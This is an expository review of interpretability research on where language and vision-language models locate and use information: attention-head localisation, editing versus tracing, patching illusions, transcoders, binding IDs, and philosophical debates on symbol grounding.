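Park, Choi and colleagues recommend scoring heads by attention from the answer tokens, while Kadir and Sonntag got their highest necessity scores using attention from the words of the question. This is probably because their tasks require the model to use the image at different times. In Park, Choi and colleagues' task, the model writes a box as several numbers in a row and can use the image before each one. Kadir and Sonntag read the probability of a letter directly after the prompt.

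In Kadir and Sonntag's test, the heads' attention to the image mattered while the model processed the question and the options. Blocking the best photograph-based set's attention to the image at those positions alone gave a necessity score of 0.140, about the same as blocking it at all positions. Blocking it only at the last token gave a score of 0.000.

This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that image information reaches the answer through the question words more often when the prompt lists the options. Kadir and Sonntag's prompts always list them, so their test is biased against heads that read the image from the last token. An open question such as "What animal is this?" would test gaze heads more fairly. Even then, masking might have little effect, because models can recognise objects by another route.

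The two recommendations also conflict less than they seem to. In five more models, Kadir and Sonntag found that heads from answer tokens had necessity scores similar to or higher than those of heads from question words. Heads from the last token scored close to zero in four of these models, but in Qwen3.5-9B they scored 0.223, as high as the other heads. Testing both kinds of heads on both tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

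### A checklist for claims about heads

1. Describe how you found the heads. Give the model, the wording of the question, the source positions, the images and the number of heads. Repeat the search on two halves of the data to see how stable the set is.
2. Separate search from testing. Choose the heads and their number on one set of images and test them on another, or report results for every number tried. Gandikota and Bau's steering accuracy was 36% with 5 heads and peaked at 100.
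3. Match the claim to the test. Steering tests whether heads can control an answer, masking whether the model needs them, and conflicting inputs whether it normally uses them.
4. Use more than one task. Include an open question, one that lists the options, and one with a longer answer, because the model may read the image at different positions in each.
5. Draw many random sets. Match them to the tested set in heads per layer and, if possible, in attention to the image. Testing 12 sets at the 5% level takes about 240 random sets for each. Report the size of the effect as well as the rank.
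6. Check for general damage. Hide an equally large part of the image that doesn't matter, and ask questions that need only text.
7. Vary the strength of steering. An effect that appears only when heads lose all their normal attention says little about their ordinary role.
8. Check the questions themselves. Try a blank image and a wrong one. In Kadir and Sonntag's conversion of CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, the answer was "1" about 80% of the time.
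9. Test what the heads carry, for example with resample ablation on matched images.

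## What a location leaves unexplained about the mechanism

Wu and colleagues found that their 12-layer model predicts the right word less well without its aggregate heads. Suppose a further test showed that head 8 of layer 7, which stands out in the horse prompt, matters on its own. We would know that something useful passes through it to "the", but not why the head attends to "horse" rather than "picture", what it copies from there, or which later components use the result. We also wouldn't know where the model connects the horse in the scene with the spoken word "horse", which is the main question for symbol grounding.

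### Three places where the scene word could become the spoken word

The two "horse" tokens have unrelated vectors before training. By the end of the run, the vector at "the" has to favour the spoken one, so the model must convert one into the other somewhere along the way. Leaving out other heads and rescaling, the route is

$$\text{scene token} \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; h_e \;\xrightarrow{\;W_O W_V\;}\; \Delta h_T \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \text{spoken token}$$

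Here $f$ is what layers 1–6 do at the position of the painted horse, and $h_e$ is the resulting state. The head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn this state into the vector $\Delta h_T$, which the head adds at "the", and $g$ is everything that happens there afterwards. The conversion could take place in any of the three steps:

- At the scene token. Early feed-forward layers add a representation of the spoken "horse", and the head copies it.
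- In the head. The state $h_e$ still represents only the scene token, and the head's matrices turn it into the spoken one.
- In later layers. The head copies the scene token's identity, and feed-forward layers at "the" convert it.

Zeroing the head sets $\Delta h_T$ to zero, which cuts the route in all three cases. Swapping its whole output between the horse and spoon runs wouldn't distinguish them either. Two other experiments would:

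| Experiment | Conversion at the scene token | Conversion in the head | Conversion in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | "Horse" becomes less likely | "Horse" becomes less likely | "Horse" becomes less likely |
| Give the head the scene token's original vector in place of $h_e$, with attention weights fixed | Support for "horse" disappears | Support remains | Support remains |
| Keep the head's output but hold all later layers at their spoon-run outputs | Support remains | Support remains | Support disappears |

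The model might also split the conversion between several steps, and then both experiments would give partial effects. The original vector is an unusual input for a head in layer 7, so the head might fail on it for that reason alone. A less disruptive version of the experiment would keep $h_e$ but replace the early feed-forward outputs at that position with their averages over all 100 nouns.

### Whether a location shows where to edit

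If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact through a small change to one feed-forward layer's weights. Hase and colleagues tested the reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. They measured the tracing effect for every fact at each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, such as Sweden, at one of nine layers, and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

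$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

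These percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

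Causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change best alters the output. Many layers could hold the same fact, and an edit at one layer may override what the model has stored at others. A successful edit therefore can't confirm that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with attention heads. They began with an earlier method that makes the model Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. The method uses probes to select the heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. With this method, editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

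Wang and Veitch then trained the edit, so that each set of heads got close to its best possible edit. The selected heads now did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did many random sets of 16. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched the full fine-tuning. If that sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model could do the same.

This result weakens claims based on steering more than claims based on removal. A trained edit can introduce a signal the head doesn't normally produce, while removing a head takes away only what it was contributing. Wu and colleagues' claim is based on removal, so it isn't directly affected.

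Editing can also help separate the weights that produce a signal from the components that pass it on. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, keep the input the same, and measure how much this restores an internal state associated with following the instruction. Their analysis suggests that early components produce the relevant signals, heads in the middle layers collect and route them, and later components turn them into text. A middle-layer head can therefore matter a great deal for following instructions even if its own weights don't implement that ability.

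Researchers could try this on Wu and colleagues' model, using the checkpoints from steps 5,000 and 20,000 as the pair. Sun and colleagues replace only each head's query and output matrices, because some models share key and value matrices between heads. To test whether a head converts the scene word, researchers would also have to replace $W_V$. Even then, a single transplant could fail because the new weights depend on changes elsewhere in the trained model.

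### States the model never produces

Interventions can put a network into states that no ordinary input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including reconstructing a state with a sparse autoencoder, produced states that differed from the model's ordinary states by more than ordinary states differ from one another.

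They built a tiny network with three units to show why this can matter. It answers A if the sum of their outputs is positive and B otherwise. The third unit's output is $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for all four natural inputs. To change the answer from B to A, they added the difference between the average A state and the average B state, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
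|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, so researchers who saw only the answers would count both as successes. But the first edit works entirely through unit 3, which plays no part in any natural run, while the second works through unit 1, which also produces A for one of the natural inputs.

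An unnatural state can't mislead a study of later layers if the change has no effect on what those layers compute. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researchers want to claim. They recommend reporting how far altered states differ from natural ones and repeating the intervention in other contexts. Even swapping a head's outputs between two scenes can create a new combination, in which the head's output represents a spoon while the rest of the run represents a horse.

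### Patches that open an unused path

Researchers often want to find more than a head or a layer, for example a direction in a layer's state that represents "animal". They can patch one direction at a time. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the states in two runs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. The network computes three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal travels through $h_3$, since $h_1$ doesn't affect the output and $h_2$ is always zero.

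Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run in which it is 5. Patching $h_3$ gives an output of 5, as expected. Patching the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5, because it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch turns a difference in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, into a change in $h_2$, which is normally zero.

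Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained a direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8 to carry information about which name came first. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, by 46.7%. Patching the layer's whole activation increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching what remained reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

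For comparison, a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it, and still removed 127.5% after the same correction. We would expect this if the residual stream really carries the information at that depth.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the method for training such directions, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the correction can reject good explanations. In the copying network, it rejects even $h_3$, the value that carries the signal. Removing the part of $h_3$'s direction that can't affect the output reduces the patched result from 5 to 1.8. They also point out that the direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would treat as finding nothing.

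Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect can matter even if it changes few answers, because several components may each contribute part of a signal. Both sides agree that the feed-forward part of layer 8 has little to do with name order, but they disagree over whether the trained direction is an illusion or a weak result. The reply does show that the correction is unreliable as a general test. Comparing the direction with the whole layer is more informative here. If replacing the entire layer doesn't produce the same effect, there is reason to doubt that the direction carries the information.

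The same mechanism may explain why edits work in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. ROME could therefore insert a fact by activating an unused path in a layer that never stored the original fact.

### Different explanations that pass the same test

The copying network also shows that two explanations can pass the same test perfectly: that $h_3$ holds the input, and that a combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ does. Patching either direction replaces $x$ with the new input every time. A possible reason to prefer $h_3$, that $h_2$ is always zero, depends on the coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the hidden values, the supposedly illusory direction plays the role of $h_3$. They regard this as less of a problem in real transformers, where such a rotation would have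 to mix the activations of separate components.

The problem grows when researchers allow more complicated translations between a network's states and the steps of an explanation. According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that with a sufficiently powerful non-linear translation, and under some further assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to a network. The translation can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. For example, if a state contains enough information to identify the whole input, a flexible function could compute "horse" from it, and researchers could label the result "the head's output". Grant and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues (2024), among others, for evidence that circuits can be redundant or combine in ways that are hard to enumerate.

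Simple translations and tests on new examples reduce this freedom. Wu, Geiger and colleagues criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one answer, so the result fits the uninteresting explanation that the direction simply returns that answer. In the horse example, even a direction that worked for nouns outside its training set could represent either the scene word or the spoken word.

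### Path patching

Activation patching changes what every later component receives from a head. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes what just one of them receives. To test whether the feed-forward part of layer 9 uses the output of head 8 in layer 7, researchers would run the horse prompt and alter only that component's input:

$$\tilde{h} = h - o(\text{horse}) + o(\text{spoon})$$

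Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the component, and $o$ is what the head adds to the stream in each run. All other components receive the original stream, except for changes caused by layer 9's new output. If "horse" becomes less likely, layer 9 was using what the head added. The last experiment in the table of three places is also a form of path patching, because it leaves open only the direct path from the head to the output.

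For example, Kevin Wang's team explained how a route in GPT-2 small works. In Makelov and colleagues' summary, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid. Heads in layers 9–11 use this signal in their queries, so they attend to the other name and copy it. Removing the heads one by one would not have revealed that the signal concerns a position, or that it acts on the later heads' attention.

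Path patching assumes that whole heads and layers are the right units. It also needs many runs. In a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, head 8 of layer 7 has 187 single-step paths to test: the query, key and value inputs of 60 later heads, six feed-forward layers, and the output. Each patch gives a component an input that mixes activations from two runs, so Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural states also applies.

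### Testing what a state carries

Researchers can find out what a head's output represents by copying it from prompts that share only one property with the original. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) does this with three-word patterns. In one, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp", and the model has to continue a new pair of words by the same rule.

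With one example in the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B was right 60% of the time. When Wessel replaced the outputs of a group of heads with their outputs from a prompt with ten examples, accuracy rose to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. The heads must therefore carry information about the rule that doesn't depend on the words. In Gemma 2-2B, prompts with different words gave only 69% of the improvement that prompts with shared words did, and in Qwen 3-4B only 52%, so the same kind of head may also carry information about particular words.

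Wessel also tested which components use this information. Adding an average of the relevant heads' outputs to Gemma's residual stream raised its accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also zeroed nine later heads that retrieve the answer, accuracy was only 13%. The added vector was 25 times its original length, which could have put the model in an unnatural state. But random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

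To study grounding, researchers could take head 8's output from "the farmer fed a horse" and insert it into the spoon version of the original prompt. If "horse" becomes likely, the head carries information about the object that doesn't depend on the sentence. Repeating the test with an output from a cow scene would show how much of that information is specific to horses. These tests can't reveal a property that all the prompts share, so they depend on researchers choosing the right properties to vary.

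### Tracing features with transcoders

Path patching still treats a feed-forward layer as a single unit. A transcoder breaks it down into thousands of simpler features. It is a separate network, trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input while keeping only a few features active:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is one feature's activation, and the matching column of $W_d$ is what the feature adds to the output. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input, so it describes a state but not how the model computes the next one.

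In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every layer of Gemma 3-4B-IT. Each transcoder has 40,960 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. For a word in a photo caption, they multiplied each feature's activation by an estimate of its effect on the word's logit, then summed these products for each image patch. Like saliency, this is a first-order estimate. They also traced connections from image patches through features to the word.

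They checked the estimates by zeroing the ten highest-scoring patches. In the examples they show, these patches lie closer to the named object than those chosen with sparse autoencoders, and zeroing them lowers the word's probability more. The evidence is limited to individual pictures, with no average over many captions and no comparison with random patches.

As a control, the researchers paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the ten highest-scoring patches had almost no effect. But removing any ten patches should have almost no effect if the image is irrelevant, so this result is weak evidence that the method chooses the right ones. The traces themselves are more informative, because they showed few connections between the image and the answer.

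Damianos and colleagues also used the shape of the traces to predict which of 150 answers were hallucinated. A simple classifier ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 68% of the time (an AUC of 0.68), compared with 55% for random guessing in the same test. The traces therefore contain some information about errors, but too little to detect them reliably.

The features are also hard to interpret. Only four of the 40,960 in a layer were active for a single token, and about half were active for between 21 and 100. A feature active for many tokens could still have one clear meaning, such as "animal", but researchers have to establish this for each feature. The transcoders also leave an average of 4.9% of the variance in each layer's output unexplained, and a trace can miss whatever the unexplained part contributes.

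In Wu and colleagues' small model, transcoders could help locate the conversion from scene word to spoken word. A feature at the painted horse that responds to the scene token and promotes the spoken one through head 8 would suggest that the conversion happens before the head. A similar feature at "the" in a later layer would suggest that it happens after the head. If the conversion happens in the head's matrices, transcoders can't show it directly, because they describe only the feed-forward layers. Researchers would then have to examine $W_V$ and $W_O$, for example by checking whether these matrices map each of the 100 scene nouns to its spoken counterpart.

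## Whether the located computation is grounded meaning

If researchers showed that head 8's matrices turn the painted "horse" into the spoken one, they would know how one token leads to the other. They still couldn't answer the question Harnad asked in 1990, which is whether the spoken word is about horses for the model itself or only for the people who read its output.

### What Harnad asked of a symbol

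Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers make sense to a Chinese speaker outside only because that speaker knows Chinese. Harnad wanted to know how symbols could have a meaning of their own that isn't "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

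Dictionaries raise the same problem. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and shows that nobody could learn all of it from definitions alone, because the definitions are circular. A learner must already know some of the words and can then learn the rest from their definitions.

Harnad's solution was to give those first words their meaning through the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two kinds of representation that he required beneath the symbols. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what an object projects onto the senses, and they let a system tell objects apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that members of a category share, so the system can identify a horse as a horse. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can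 combine to build all its other symbols. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

Harnad has since applied this standard to language models in *Language Writ Large* (2024), where he compares ChatGPT to a super-dictionary that can extend any definition for as long as the reader likes. ChatGPT helps people whose own words are grounded, but he considers the model completely ungrounded.

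### A causal link, but which one?

Wu and colleagues argue that earlier studies of vision-language models equated grounding with correlations, such as attention that overlaps the named object. They read Harnad as requiring a causal link between a symbol and the thing it stands for, so they treat grounding as a mechanism that researchers can follow through training, find in particular attention heads, and test by intervening.

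Removing the heads tests a causal link from a representation of the scene to the next word. Harnad also required a link from the horse to the representation. In the transcripts of child speech, that link passes through a person who recognised what was happening and wrote it down. The test prompts lack even this indirect link, because GPT-4o mini wrote the scenes and they describe no real events. The scene words therefore depend on other people's meanings, which is the dependence Harnad wanted to eliminate.

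The heads may therefore only retrieve a word and translate it. Someone who knows neither Finnish nor Hungarian could learn from enough parallel texts to supply "ló" whenever they saw "hevonen", without knowing that both mean "horse". If we removed the part of their brain that looks up the Finnish word, they would get worse at supplying the Hungarian one, just as the model gets worse without its aggregate heads. Giving the two forms separate tokens doesn't change this, because the model still has only words to translate.

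Wu and colleagues partly concede this. They call the text experiment a proxy for grounding and say it can naturally be viewed as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols connect to each other.

### What the images add

The image version is a good reply to the translation objection. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, so it produces patch vectors from the photograph without using words. These vectors are also plausible candidates for Harnad's sensory representations, because the encoder computes them from the pixels and can learn features that different horses share.

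The evidence is weaker for pictures than for text, and it doesn't show that the model can identify the object, which Harnad required. The prompts were questions that call for a name, such as "what is it?", but the model still gave the right noun a very low probability. This doesn't prove that the model can't identify objects, because an answer could also begin with "a" or "it's". Ranking the 100 test nouns by probability for each picture would measure identification more directly.

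LLaVA's CLIP encoder learned from captions as well as images, so the heads may again be doing something close to translation. This makes LLaVA weaker evidence that the link arises inside the language model. It matters less for Harnad's question, because CLIP also works from pixels, and a system that learned its visual categories with the help of captions can still recognise horses by how they look.

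### Binding

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle. The list "red, blue, square, circle" fits it, but fits a picture of a blue square and a red circle equally well. Binding is whatever records which colour belongs to which shape.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding in text, mainly with LLaMA-30B. A typical passage says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model can't store the pairing of Bob with Thailand in its weights, because the next passage may put Bob in France. It must represent the pairing in its internal states as it reads.

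They found that the model gives the members of each pair a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag is a vector added to the representation of the word:

$$Z_{\text{France}} = f(\text{France}) + b(0), \qquad Z_{\text{Thailand}} = f(\text{Thailand}) + b(1)$$

Here $Z$ is the state at the country's position, $f$ represents the country, and $b(0)$ and $b(1)$ are the tags of the first and second pairs. Alice and Bob have tags that correspond to those of their countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches his.

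Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then added it to one country's state and subtracted it from the other's, which swaps the tags but leaves the countries unchanged. The table shows the share of answers that still agreed with the original passage.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
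|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors used instead | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, so general damage can't explain the errors. The tags also carried over between tasks. In passages with three people, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71 accuracy, compared with 0.88 for tags from the passages' own task and 0.33 for chance.

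Models also bind in other ways. Feng and Steinhardt describe a different mechanism that models use in a question-answering task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms help.

In pictures, an object's position can serve as the tag. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of two objects and a caption that described only one, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". Heads mainly in layers 18–21 computed the other object's position, and heads mainly in layers 21–27 used that position to retrieve the object's features. Cui and colleagues found the same order in the same model, where a square's position came before its colour.

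To test the mechanism, Assouel and colleagues placed four objects in a grid and asked the model for the colour of one. They then swapped the position information in the key vectors of two objects' patches. Making this swap in layers 21–28 caused the model to give the other object's colour with 93–99% effectiveness.

Weak position information also seems to cause errors. In grids of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects were fairly distinct and 59% when they shared more colours and shapes. Replacing the last token's state at layer 18 with an average from the easier grids raised accuracy on the harder grids to 70%. This is good evidence that position information matters, though only for one model.

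In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues three-word patterns like "lamp river lamp". Early heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict the next role, and later heads retrieve the word that fills it. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Yang and colleagues compared this with removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, which is a weaker test than a comparison with random heads. They also note that the roles aren't fully abstract, because the heads' outputs keep some information about the specific words.

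### How binding differs from reference

The horse prompt doesn't require binding in this sense. It mentions only one animal, and the painted "horse" corresponds to the spoken one in every conversation, so the model can store the connection in its weights. "Symbol binding" fits the text experiment only in the loose sense that the model connects two symbols.

Even genuine binding wouldn't amount to reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on sequences of tokens that stood for nothing. Each sequence contained two pairs followed by the first member of one pair, and the network had to supply the second. Swapping the binding information reversed the answers in 100% of cases, so the networks bound tokens that had no referents. Reference doesn't require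 binding either. A smoke alarm's signal is about smoke, but the alarm doesn't have to track which property belongs to which object.

One of Li and Webb's networks had no attention heads and still reached 100% by processing all the positions together in ordinary feed-forward layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that attention heads are crucial for symbolic structure in language models, which is true of transformers but not of neural networks in general.

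### What other accounts would count as evidence

Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

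Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt it would, because language models often answer such questions plausibly. But a good answer wouldn't show whether the octopus meant anything by it.

In the text version of Wu and colleagues' experiment, the octopus would get a second cable carrying descriptions of the islands in another code. In the image version it would get photographs, which is a real change from getting only messages. Locating attention heads could show that a word depends on the photographs instead of the other messages. It couldn't show that the model tracks anyone's intentions, because the experiment never varies what a speaker wants. To test that, researchers would have to keep the scene constant and change the speaker's purpose.

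Localisation is more useful for the question Pavlick (2023) raises. As Wu and colleagues present the argument, we should investigate what language models can do internally rather than assume they can't represent abstract symbolic structure. Binding tags that carry over between tasks are good evidence of such structure. The aggregate heads are weaker evidence until someone shows that the same heads serve different nouns.

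Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of "grounding", which connect a representation to the world, to the senses, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of knowledge. They argue that only the connection to the world, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. Harnad's own solution fails, in their view, because it connects words to sensory representations without explaining how those representations come to be about anything. The same objection applies to the image experiment, where the heads connect a word to patch vectors.

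On their account, for a representation to refer, it must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body, and in 2023 they singled out models fine-tuned on human feedback. They don't claim that such models understand language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

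Interventions can provide evidence for the first condition by showing that a state varies with the horse in the picture and affects the word. Evidence for the second is harder to get. In Wu and colleagues' checkpoints, the heads become more important as predictions improve, but training rewarded only next-token prediction. That may have given the heads the function of carrying information about horses, or only about what people are likely to say. Because the second condition concerns history, two networks with identical weights could differ in whether their words refer, and no experiment on the finished networks could detect the difference.

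### Tests that would separate the readings

Ma removed every chunk in which a noun's scene and speech forms occur together, and found that a gap remained. A sharper test would remove whole conversations rather than chunks, and do so for only 20 of the 100 nouns. If those 20 lose their gain, the model had learned its pairs one by one. If one of them, such as "horse", still gains from a horse in the scene rather than a cow, the model has learned a more general mapping. Removing heads chosen on the other 80 nouns would then show whether the gain for these 20 depends on the same heads.

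Even if the model succeeded with text, it might only be translating, because it could match the two vocabularies by their overall patterns of use. A test with images could go further if researchers showed the model zebras only in pictures whose dialogues never mention them, and gave it separate text saying that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. If a picture of a zebra then raised the probability of the word "zebra" much more than a picture of a plain horse or a tiger did, the model would have combined words it had already linked to pictures, which comes closest to what Harnad required.

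Wu and colleagues' templates each name only one candidate referent. A harder prompt could say that the dog is sleeping and the cat is eating, and then end with "the one sleeping is the". A second version would swap the animals. Both scenes contain the same words, so a model that only retrieves animals from the scene would have no basis for changing its answer. Each scene should also appear with its clauses in the opposite order, to rule out a model that always picks the first animal.

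If the answer follows the scene, the model is binding, and researchers can check whether the gather and aggregate heads are involved. They could swap the binding information at "dog" and "cat", as Feng and Steinhardt did with countries, and see whether the answer reverses.

**Misleading associations.** Li and Webb trained some models on patterns in which each token played only one role, then tested them with the roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models that did nearly perfectly on familiar patterns failed the reversed ones, although models with a much larger vocabulary passed the reversed test.

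To test grounding, researchers could train a model on photographs in which horses always stand in fields and cows in barns, then show it a horse in a barn. Wu and colleagues' redrawn images already rule out a model that uses only the background, but they don't show which one the model follows when the animal and the background conflict. If the model calls the horse a cow, its words depend on the picture, but "cow" refers to barns at least as much as to cows.
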